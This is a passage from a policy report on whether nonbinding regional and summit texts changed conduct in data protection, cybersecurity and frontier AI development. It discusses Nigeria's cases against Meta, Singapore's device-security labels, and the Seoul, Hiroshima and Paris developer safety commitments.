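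But Greenleaf's method can't measure the OECD's full influence. European law also contains all eight OECD principles, so finding them in a new law doesn't show which source the drafters used. If the OECD had persuaded a government to legislate but the drafters had then copied the EU, Greenleaf's coding would record only the copying. The similarities show that European texts supplied much of the content, but not that the OECD and APEC had no effect.

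Europe also gave other countries an incentive to adopt similar rules, because EU law lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate. CEPA thinks countries adopted European-style rules partly to keep data flowing and partly because they shared Europe's concerns. Trade agreements could discourage such rules. *Global Data Privacy Laws 2019* (Greenleaf 2019) noted that the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, limits how far its members can restrict data exports, and that at least three members may already have made conflicting commitments.

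Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, puts more weight on the EU model's appeal and on how easily other countries could copy it. If that is right, the record supports soft law more than Greenleaf's comparison suggests, since a nonbinding text can also be attractive and easy to copy. The Ibero-American standards were both, but they succeeded as a model law, with detailed duties and rights that a parliament could enact almost as written. ASEAN's AI guides contain much less that a parliament could copy.

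### Nigeria against Meta

Passing a privacy law doesn't guarantee that a foreign company will change anything. Nigeria has tested this more thoroughly than most middle powers, in a series of cases against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

The largest case began in May 2021, after WhatsApp announced a new privacy policy worldwide. Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) investigated with the country's data protection authority for 38 months. In July 2024, the FCCPC ordered Meta to pay $220 million. It based the order on Nigeria's 2018 competition and consumer protection statute and 2019 data protection regulation, and set the amount under separate penalty rules from 2020 (Templars, *Client Alert ARCON Suit and FCCPC Order*, 2024).

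JURIST (2024) lists five violations by Meta: denying Nigerians control over their data, transferring and sharing it without authorisation, treating them worse than users elsewhere, abusing a dominant market position, and tying services together. The third depended on a comparison with other countries. European law had already secured better treatment for Europeans, so the FCCPC could point out that Meta was able to provide it and ask why Nigerians didn't get the same.

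*Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 Million fine* (Onyekachi, 2025) reports that Meta appealed on 22 grounds. Meta argued that the orders were vague, that it couldn't meet them in time, and that a consent mechanism for each piece of data would be impossible and extremely expensive to build. It also denied abusing any dominance, arguing that Nigerians could use TikTok or Google Meet instead. The Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal dismissed the appeal on 25 April 2025 and added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation. But it set aside one of the commission's orders for lack of a legal basis, as FCCPC (2025) acknowledged.

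The tribunal also accepted that foreign decisions, though not binding in Nigeria, could be persuasive. A tribunal might treat a regional guide the same way. In this case, the commission relied on national law and foreign precedents, and accounts of the ruling mention no African Union text.

The tribunal ordered Meta to return to its 2016 data-sharing policy, stop passing Nigerian users' WhatsApp data to Facebook and others without explicit consent, submit a proposed new policy within ten days, and publish that policy. In *Meta decision a vital step for competition and safeguarding rights*, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 considers such obligations especially significant because a company of Meta's size can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Meta earns the $220 million it was fined in less than half a day, based on PPC Land's figure for its advertising revenue in the third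 quarter of 2025.

WhatsApp said it would appeal again and seek to suspend the ruling (Nairametrics, 2025). Meta warned in court papers that it "may be forced to effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, according to Dawn. The FCCPC replied in *Quitting Nigeria Does Not Absolve Meta of Liability* (2025) that Meta had faced penalties in Texas, the EU, India and South Korea without threatening to leave.

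Meta stayed in Nigeria after threatening to leave. Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025) found all three services still running two months after the payment deadline, though neither side would confirm whether Meta had paid. In September 2026, after losing its first appeal, Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the commission, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

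#### The settlement with the data protection commission

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) separately investigated how Meta tracks people's behaviour to target advertising. It opened the investigation in September 2023, three months after the new Act, and in February 2025 ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million and change how it handles data on more than 60 million Nigerians. Meta sued the following month, claiming it had not had a fair hearing. The two sides settled on 30 October 2025, and the Federal High Court in Abuja adopted their terms as its judgment on 3 November.

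PPC Land reported that Meta settled for the $32.8 million. But the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies of the agreement, and its investigation, which appears as allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), found that the commission had written the sum off. Meta paid only the commission's legal fees. The specific orders went too:

| February 2025 orders | October 2025 settlement |
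|---|---|
| Seek "express, specific and unambiguous consent" for behavioural advertising | Rely on "an appropriate lawful basis" |
| Stop sending data abroad without the commission's approval | Have safeguards for transfers abroad |
| Stop collecting data on people who don't use Meta's services | No specific term |
| Give Nigerians opportunities similar to those of users in the EU and the US | No term |

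The settlement is binding, both as a contract and as a court judgment, but the NDPC accepted imprecise wording. Meta must use its "best endeavours" to keep improving, a standard about as hard to breach as ASEAN's advice that AI systems be "sufficiently secure". Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, pointed out that the Act already required most of what Meta promised.

The commission's spokesperson defended the deal as an effort to correct breaches without harming business, and said Meta was complying. In June 2026 the commission launched a two-year programme with Meta's support. The programme includes public awareness campaigns and training for data protection officers, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). Like Google's courses for African officials, the programme may be useful to Nigeria, but it doesn't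 change how Meta's products work.

Ndatse saw no strong evidence of a noticeable shift in how Meta treats Nigerians' data. He said the privacy notices and consent options they have are part of Meta's global system, which was shaped by stricter rules in places such as Europe. If so, European law did more for Nigerian users than their own regulator did. Tracy Keshi, who works on technology policy at a Nigerian journalism centre, was more cautious. She thought nobody could really assess the change without outside audits or disclosures from the commission.

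#### The courts in 2026

Nigerian courts then reached very different results. In June 2026 the Federal High Court in Lagos struck down a separate 60 billion naira penalty from the advertising regulator, ruling that the agency had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing (Business Hallmark, *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*, 2026). In September a court in Delta State dismissed a woman's $25 million privacy claim against Meta because she had not provided enough evidence (Agbo, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*, 2026).

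A civil society group and five individuals did better in Lagos, where the state's High Court held on 25 September 2026 that Meta had violated their constitutional right to privacy and the 2023 Act by profiling them for advertising. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* that the judge rejected Meta's argument that its terms of service made the profiling a contractual necessity. The court awarded the applicants $100,000 of the $200 million they had sought. More usefully, it ordered Meta to stop processing their data unlawfully and to file, by 20 November, a sworn statement that its Nigerian operations complied with the Act. Meta can appeal.

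Eleven months earlier, the NDPC had dropped its specific order on consent to behavioural advertising. Because a statute required that consent, six applicants could still go to court over it after the regulator settled with Meta. They would have had no comparable claim if Nigeria had relied on a regional guide.

The statutes gave Nigeria more than guidance could have: investigators, orders that Meta had to answer, and several ways to bring a case. But more than five years after the first investigation began, the documented changes in Meta's conduct are its support for a training programme and some general promises. A company that resists a $220 million order this hard is unlikely to agree to expensive changes requested by a body that can't fine it. It might be more willing to make changes that cost little, since much of Meta's resistance was to orders that would have cut into its advertising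 business or forced it to rebuild its consent system.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Data protection rules mostly require changes that a company can confine to one country. Meta knows which accounts are Nigerian, so it can show a new consent screen or restore the 2016 sharing policy for those users alone. The legal scholar Frankenreiter considers the cost of treating users differently by country central to whether an online company extends a strict privacy rule to everyone. Where that cost is low, even a complete victory for Nigeria may change nothing elsewhere.

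Frontier model training isn't divided by country in this way, because users in Lagos and Oslo share the same model. If a regulator wants one person's data deleted, a company can remove it from a database, but it can't easily remove what a finished model has learned from it. The developer therefore has more reason to refuse a request about training than a request for a consent screen, but if it agrees, the change reaches users in Oslo as well as Lagos.

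Success in data protection is thus better evidence about AI deployment than about development. Data protection does affect development when companies train models on personal data. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train its AI or face a fine of 50,000 reais a day. Meta paused, and at the end of August the authority let it resume on condition that it notify users and make it easier for them to object. Within two months, Brazil had slightly changed what went into a model's training. The authority acted under Brazil's 2018 statute, which closely follows the GDPR, and not under the OAS principles.

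## What regional cybersecurity norms achieved

Governments have relied more on nonbinding texts in cybersecurity than in data protection. Some of these texts are norms for how governments should behave online, and others are technical standards for how manufacturers should build devices. The norms have led to contacts and training, but no visible reduction in hacking by states. The standards have probably changed some products, though a compulsory rule helped.

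### Eleven norms for governments

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly endorsed them by consensus the same year. Under the norms, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use its own territory for unlawful attacks. It should answer other states' requests for help, encourage people to report software flaws, and take reasonable steps to secure the supply chain for digital products.

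The norm on critical infrastructure covers only activity that a government conducts or "knowingly" supports, that breaks the government's existing obligations under international law, and that intentionally causes damage. A government accused of shutting down a foreign power station could therefore deny that it knew about the attack, that it meant to cause damage, or that the attack broke international law.

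ASEAN's cybersecurity ministers subscribed to all eleven norms "in principle" in 2018, before any other region did. About six years later, ASEAN finished a checklist of steps for putting them into practice, prepared with help from two UN bodies (ASEAN, 2025). The checklist divides the steps for each norm among policy, operational, technical, legal and diplomatic officials. For critical infrastructure, a government could publish its view of how international law applies, get its military to agree not to attack such targets unlawfully, and set up independent oversight, such as a parliamentary committee.

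An outsider could check whether a government had published its view or set up the committee. But governments only have to consider the steps in light of their own priorities and capacities, so a government that took none of the steps could still say it had followed the checklist. The checklist shows that a group working by consensus can make a general text much more specific, although ASEAN took six years to do it.

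### Contact points and exercises

The OAS focused on confidence-building measures, which are practical steps to stop governments from misreading one another. Its members agreed on the first two on 4 May 2018, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Good Cyber Story*, and now have eleven.

Under one of these measures, each government names a policy official whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) describes the procedure. The caller mentions the measure, describes the incident and asks for information. The other official answers immediately or promises to look into it and, if possible, says roughly when to expect a reply. A call does not count as an accusation, so Chile could ask Peru about an attack that came through Peruvian servers without implying that Peru's government was responsible.

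By 2025 the OAS directory listed 84 contacts, 22 of them in foreign ministries. The OAS secretariat regularly sends test messages and reports high response rates. About 70% of member states share their national cybersecurity policies, and the organisation has trained more than 850 officials since 2017. It is less clear how much the contacts help in a crisis. Several governments called the Conti group's large 2022 ransomware campaign a turning point for regional cooperation, but that may mean only that the attack showed them why they needed the network.

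Other regions have similar arrangements. ASEAN has a regional emergency response team, whose eight functions include sharing information and running exercises, according to RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore. The Economic Community of West African States adopted its own confidence-building measures in 2024, but Pleil found that it had not yet implemented them.

The regional contact lists also influenced the UN. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) reports that governments explicitly drew on regional experience when they agreed to create a global directory of contacts. By its launch in May 2024, 92 states had nominated a contact. The first test was an email asking each contact to reply within 24 hours, and the first simulation exercise followed in March 2025.

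### The African Union's common position

The African Union instead interpreted law that already binds states. In 2023 hackers attacked the African Union Commission's systems, Kenyan government data systems and Nigerian election infrastructure, according to Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024). On 29 January 2024 the Peace and Security Council unanimously adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*. Unlike the Malabo Convention, the common position needed no ratifications.

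*Common position of the African Union (2024)*, which CCDCOE reproduces in full, holds that a state acts unlawfully whenever it enters computer systems on another state's territory without authorisation, even if it does no harm. Under this position, a foreign intelligence agency that copied emails from a ministry in Accra would violate Ghana's sovereignty even if it broke nothing. The United States and Germany would disagree, because they hold that a minor intrusion violates sovereignty only if it causes some harm, such as physical damage or a loss of function.

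Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) lists only France, Iran and Switzerland as states that had previously taken the stricter view of sovereignty. The African Union has 55 members, so its common position greatly changed the balance of opinion about a binding rule, and international law depends partly on what states accept as law. There is no sign, however, that any intelligence agency has stopped copying emails because of the common position. The African Union also couldn't easily do the same for AI training, since there is no established rule of international law on how a company trains a model.

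### Continued intrusions

States and the groups they support kept hacking after the UN General Assembly endorsed the norms in 2015. Russia did not block the endorsement. Two years later, malicious code from a Russia-backed group caused chaos in companies and governments, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), which notes that some have called it the most devastating cyberattack in history.

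Southeast Asia still suffers cyber intrusions. In *After the Checklist*, an article for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Gatra Priyandita notes that ASEAN's members have very different relationships with the actor most often implicated, which he doesn't name. He thinks they are therefore unlikely to condemn it by consensus any time soon. Singapore increasingly attributes attacks in public, but without explicitly naming a state. ASEAN has no shared process for deciding whether someone has broken a norm, and some governments objected to using the UN directory to judge other states' conduct.

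Even a government that wants to enforce the norms may not know who attacked it. Pleil explains that states can hire outside hackers and deny involvement, and that attackers plant false clues, such as text in a foreign language or code from another group. Governments also find it hard to tell whether software hidden in an electricity company's network is meant for spying or for causing a blackout later. Some governments that do identify the attacker keep quiet for political reasons.

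Regional norms can reduce hacking without reducing the number of publicly known intrusions. To use invented figures, suppose a government's hackers break into 100 foreign systems in a year and the victims discover 30 of the intrusions. The norms then lead the government to cut its intrusions to 50 a year, but victims get better at detection and discover 60% of them, which is again 30.

The contact networks pass the first two tests of influence because governments named officials to the OAS directory in response to an OAS measure calling for it. For the third test, the closest equivalent to a change in AI development is a change in the hacking itself, and there is no public evidence of one. Because hacking is secretive, this lack of evidence counts less against the norms, but it also leaves their supporters without a documented success.

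### Whether AI training is as hard to observe

Outsiders also usually can't see what an AI developer removed from its training data, which tests it ran, or whether a bad result delayed a release. They may not know that a model exists if the company uses it only internally.

Attribution is much easier with AI models, though, because developers normally release them under their own names. If a new model refuses to answer a dangerous question in Khmer that the previous one answered, outsiders can be fairly sure which company made the change, but they may not know how or why.

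Developers also have more reason to reveal good conduct than governments do. A company that has tested its model in Khmer can publish the results to reassure customers, while a government is unlikely to disclose which foreign hospitals it decided not to hack. The poor record of the cyber norms is therefore only a partial guide to how similar norms would work for AI.

Contact networks could help governments respond to AI incidents, such as an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, but they wouldn't change how anyone trains a model. Chatham House recommends that middle powers strengthen their existing network for sharing information about AI risks, and add rapid response teams and emergency channels between governments. The OAS's experience suggests that they could do much of this without a treaty.

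### Singapore's labels for connected devices

Manufacturers are easier to check than intelligence agencies, because an inspector can buy the product. In October 2020 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore launched the Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for internet-connected consumer devices, which now covers products such as routers, cameras, door locks and lights. Each label shows the product's level with one to four asterisks, and a product has to pass the lower levels before it can reach a higher one. The table lists the agency's current requirements, from its *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers*, and the fees, from its *CLS(IoT) Updates*.

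| Level | Main requirement | How the scheme checks it | Fee (Singapore dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No shared default password, software updates, a way to report flaws | Manufacturer's declaration, with a laboratory review since April 2025 | 57 |
| 2 | Every mandatory requirement of the European standard EN 303 645 | The same | 142 |
| 3 | Security throughout the development process, no known critical weaknesses in the software | A laboratory scans the software | 633 |
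| 4 | Resistance to common attacks | A laboratory tries to break in | 2,347 |

The labels are based on EN 303 645, a technical standard from the European standards organisation ETSI. It deals with the most common weaknesses in consumer devices. For example, if every router of one model ships with the password "admin", a criminal can get into any router whose owner hasn't changed it. A tester can find this fault by comparing the passwords of two new routers.

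The scheme is voluntary for most products, but Singapore's telecommunications regulator requires at least a Level 1 label for home routers. An official from the Cyber Security Agency told Cybersecurity Magazine that routers are a special case because attackers can use them to reach everything else on a home network. The minimum will rise to Level 2, probably by the end of 2027, according to the digital ministry's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026). Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Outlines Wholistic Plan to Strengthen Cybersecurity Framework* reports that the Cyber Security Agency is also considering making Level 2 compulsory for internet-connected cameras.

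By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a label, up from 176 in July 2022. *Security in the Billions* (Mitchell, Rowley and colleagues, 2022) found that 148 of those 176 were at Level 1 and that routers accounted for more than half of the labels. Much of the early growth therefore came from routers, the only product that the law required to have a label.

Agreements with other countries make the label more valuable to manufacturers, since Singapore is a small market:

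- **Finland** gives its own label to products at Level 3 or above, and a manufacturer can get both labels with one application.
- **Germany** recognises products at Level 2 or above.
- **South Korea** has treated Level 3 as equal to the "Basic" level of its own certificate since January 2025.

Singapore recognises the three countries' labels in return. It also counts compliance with a British product security law as Level 1, and an agreement with Japan took effect on 1 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels*.

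A label granted under one agreement doesn't count under another, so a manufacturer that gets a Singapore label because it already has a Finnish one can't use the Singapore label to obtain Germany's. Singapore and its five partners would need fifteen bilateral agreements to all recognise one another's labels. The agency's official called such arrangements a short-term solution and said Singapore was working on an international framework to align the schemes.

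### Whether foreign manufacturers changed their products

Companies might have redesigned their devices to earn a label, or requested labels for devices that already qualified. The best evidence of redesign is a presentation by one of the agency's directors. *Transforming Mindsets, Harmonising Standards* (Lim, 2022) reports that manufacturers needed time to make engineering changes and set up policies for supporting their products. New applicants took an average of 60 days to get a Level 1 label, compared with two days for experienced ones.

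This suggests that the label did more than reward existing products. But Lim doesn't say which companies made engineering changes, or how much of the 60 days went on paperwork. The agency also has an interest in presenting its scheme as a success.

Some foreign companies didn't need to change anything. Singapore gave Level 3 labels to several watches from the Finnish company Polar because they already had Finland's label. Finland likewise gave its label to three routers from the Taiwanese company Asus because they already had Singapore's.

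More recent Asus routers exceed the legal minimum, which is Level 1. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, a list of registered products, includes nine that received Level 2 labels on 12 February 2026. A TP-Link router registered the next day had only Level 1. Asus may have wanted to stand out in Singapore's shops, but it may have had other reasons. Germany recognises labels only from Level 2 upwards, and less than three weeks after Asus received its labels, Singapore announced that Level 2 would become compulsory for home routers. Asus may also have built the required features for customers elsewhere before it applied.

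There is little evidence about the scheme's wider effects. In 2022 Mitchell and colleagues urged Singapore to study whether shops were selling fewer insecure devices and whether the labels had any impact abroad. The agency says it tracks the number of labels, whether products move to higher levels, and the number of infected devices. An international operation in 2025 found more than 2,700 infected devices in Singapore, including routers. Households could keep routers they had bought before the scheme began, so this doesn't show that the labels failed.

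On the three tests of influence, the labels do better than the norms for governments:

- **Did conduct change?** Probably, for at least some manufacturers, if Lim's account of engineering changes is right.
- **Would it have changed anyway?** The case for influence is strongest for home routers, since a manufacturer needs a label to sell them in Singapore. It is weaker for manufacturers that also sell in Britain, where the law now requires similar basic protections.
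- **Did the change reach development?** Passwords and update systems are part of a product's design, so the changes were made before sale. But a manufacturer could install different software on the routers it sends to Singapore, and no study has checked how often one design serves every market.

ASEAN would deserve little credit even if Singapore's labels changed products worldwide. Singapore launched the labels two years after ASEAN subscribed to the UN norms, one of which concerns the security of digital products, but it took the technical requirements from a European standard. ASEAN later suggested in its checklist that governments adopt certification schemes with marks that consumers can easily recognise and other countries accept. Singapore already had such a scheme and had co-chaired the committee planning how ASEAN would implement the norms, so the checklist may well have followed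 Singapore's example.

### What regional AI guidance lacks

Singapore's scheme has four features that are missing from the regional AI texts:

| Feature | Singapore's device labels | Regional AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Precise requirement | For example, no shared default password | Mostly general wording, such as "sufficiently secure" |
| Test | Laboratory reviews, software scans and attempted break-ins | General advice to test, with no set procedure or passing score |
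| Visible mark | One to four asterisks, which shoppers can compare | None |
| Compulsory minimum | Level 1 for home routers | None |

A nonbinding ASEAN guide could define what counts as a dangerous answer in Khmer, describe how to test for it, and design a mark for models that pass. A bank choosing between two chatbots could then compare them without hiring its own specialists, and a developer whose model passed could show the mark to customers.

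Requirements for an AI label would be harder to write than those for routers. A router either has a shared password or it doesn't, whereas a model might refuse a dangerous question and then answer a reworded version. Singapore's labels also last up to three years, during which a frontier developer may release several new models. An AI label would have to expire much sooner or apply only to the version that passed.

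A voluntary guide can't make a minimum standard compulsory. Singapore set a low compulsory standard for the device it considered most dangerous to others, and is raising it now that manufacturers have had several years to adapt. An ASEAN member could do the same for AI, but only through national law.

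## Nonbinding commitments that developers sign themselves

Regional AI guidance mostly addresses governments and local organisations, so a frontier developer can ignore it without breaking a promise. But since 2024, developers have themselves signed several nonbinding texts, often at summits hosted by middle powers. Some of these texts directly cover training and testing, so they are the strongest case that soft law can affect frontier development.

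### The promises made in Seoul

The United Kingdom and South Korea, both middle powers, held an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. On its opening day, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, along with Mistral AI from France, Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Four more joined later.

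Each company promised to assess severe risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below them. The strongest promise, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds. According to MLex (2025), the companies were expected to publish their frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

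Most frameworks rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, then the company must add stronger safeguards before releasing it.

The Seoul text is far more specific than ASEAN's guide, so anyone can check whether a company has published a framework by a given date. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and a company that sets them very high can keep its promise for years without changing anything.

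### How many companies published

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The table sorts the companies by whether they published before or after signing.

| Record by December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before signing | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic |
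| Published after signing | Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI |
| Published, but the order is unclear | Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) published a framework. But nationality doesn't explain the whole pattern, since G42 published one and the Technology Innovation Institute did not, and both are from the United Arab Emirates. Mistral hadn't published a framework either, though it may have given one to the European Commission, since it signed the EU's Code of Practice.

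Publishing a framework also fulfils only part of the Seoul promise. According to the December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), nine frameworks set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, have all three. Fewer than a third of the signatories had therefore written down the main things they promised, and Anthropic has since weakened its conditions for halting.

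### What reviewers made of the frameworks

The most detailed review is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers then at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter risk management. It scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

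Those scores are very low, but the standard is demanding for such a young industry, and a different group might have weighted the criteria differently. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get if it copied its competitors' best answer to each criterion. Most companies could therefore promise much more without devising new commitments.

Some of the frameworks' weakest parts are among the most important to the Seoul promise. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because outsiders cannot tell from words such as "severe" and "acceptable" when a company has exceeded its own limit. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

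Developers outside the frontier sometimes promised more than frontier developers. G42, for example, scored 38% on risk governance, against 12% for Google DeepMind, partly because it committed to yearly external audits. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such a company may find ambitious promises easier to make because it faces less pressure to carry them out. They also stress that they scored only documents, so a company with a vague framework might still test its models carefully.

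### Frameworks that changed

Several companies later rewrote their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues compared versions from two of them:

- **xAI** promised in February 2025 to have outside experts test its safeguards. By August it had replaced this with a statement that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately also became "may notify".
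- **Google DeepMind** had set one threshold at AI that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Its third version, from September 2025, refers only to "historical rates". The company also allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. On the other hand, it added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers.

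The most important change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause development and deployment unilaterally. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that future models would need. An executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

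The same revision made the policy stricter about disclosure, even as it became more lenient about stopping. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, submit it to outside reviewers. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them.

Dropping the pause is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic promised in Seoul. The UK and South Korean governments could not fine the company and had no procedure for complaints, but its reputation suffered. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded such commitments were worthless.

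### Whether Seoul caused the frameworks

The Seoul commitments can't have caused the four frameworks that existed before their companies signed. Google DeepMind's may be a partial exception, because the company published its first version only days before the summit and could have had the date in mind. The Seoul text itself drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation.

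The best evidence of influence comes from the seven companies that published only after signing. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all released their first versions in February 2025, the month of the deadline, although xAI's was a draft. Companies that had planned to publish anyway would have had little reason to do so in the same month.

All twelve companies on METR's list had signed the commitments. That doesn't show whether signing led them to publish or whether the same companies were willing to do both.

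One of the three main rival explanations is competition for reputation. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, which shows that companies will copy one another without a summit. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had not followed by May 2024, so competition alone had not been enough for them.

Expected regulation is a more plausible explanation. While the late adopters were writing their frameworks, independent experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice, which would require something similar. A company could have published its framework early to influence the Code or prepare for it. This explains why a company would want a framework in 2025, but not why so many chose February, since the EU's duties began only in August.

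Pressure from the US government doesn't explain the timing well either, because President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025. British pressure is a more likely explanation, as the UK had made such frameworks a theme of its 2023 summit. But this hardly weakens the case that the Seoul commitments had influence, because the UK is a middle power and had helped write them.

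The Seoul commitments therefore probably led several companies to publish safety frameworks sooner. The gain may have been less than a year for the largest American developers, since European and Californian law would soon have required a framework, and longer for Naver and G42.

The clearest account of a published framework changing a developer's conduct comes from Anthropic, which says that its policy pushed it to build better classifiers. In May 2025 it switched on a stricter set of safeguards, which included these classifiers and protection against theft of the model. Security of that kind counts as development. But this is the company's own account, and the policy was written eight months before the Seoul summit.

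### Hiroshima and New Delhi

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes the United States, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of what it called the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code, in which companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, test models and protect them from theft. About twenty organisations took part in the first round that spring, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

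Every company answers the same questions, so readers can compare two companies more easily than by reading two frameworks with different headings. But the OECD publishes the answers without grading or verifying them. A company that does very little can participate fully by describing just that. If a company improves a test because its answer would otherwise be embarrassing, outsiders will rarely find out.

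At the next AI summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, frontier developers and several Indian companies made two voluntary commitments. They would share anonymised information about how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills. They would also strengthen tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures.

The second commitment comes closer than any regional text to calling for a safety test in Khmer or Swahili. But it doesn't specify which languages to test or what result is good enough, and a company could satisfy it by testing only whether a model answers everyday questions correctly in Hindi. Developers also have a commercial reason to run that test because India's market is huge, so a company running it would be weak evidence of the summit's influence.

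### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Others could still sign it. A copy in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

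Parts of the Paris Call concern development. Developers commit to being able to shut down a model "during training and internal use", when no customer has access to it. They also promise to disclose known risks, and join governments and researchers in promising a common framework for evaluating frontier models. If they completed that framework, a buyer in Jakarta could compare two models' test results directly.

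Other parts of the declaration require little. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company can comply without changing what it does. They acknowledge that people can remove a model's safeguards, but they don't promise a particular response. The text contains no deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that it sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak.

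Shared limits would have helped with the problem Anthropic described in February. If a company refuses to pause mainly because its competitors won't, a limit that applied to all of them might help, provided each could check that the others were respecting it, but another promise that each company interprets for itself doesn't. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign the Paris Call, however, so even a strict limit in it would have left the signatories exposed to competition.

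#### A comparison with Washington

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed with their own government a voluntary agreement that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Of these companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris six weeks later.

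This suggests that who asks matters more than whether a text is binding. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two texts differ and a company might have objected to a particular clause in the French one. Google and Nvidia were also willing to sign a British text, the Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting with King Charles III. But those principles are mostly broad ideas, such as that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", so a developer would struggle to breach them.

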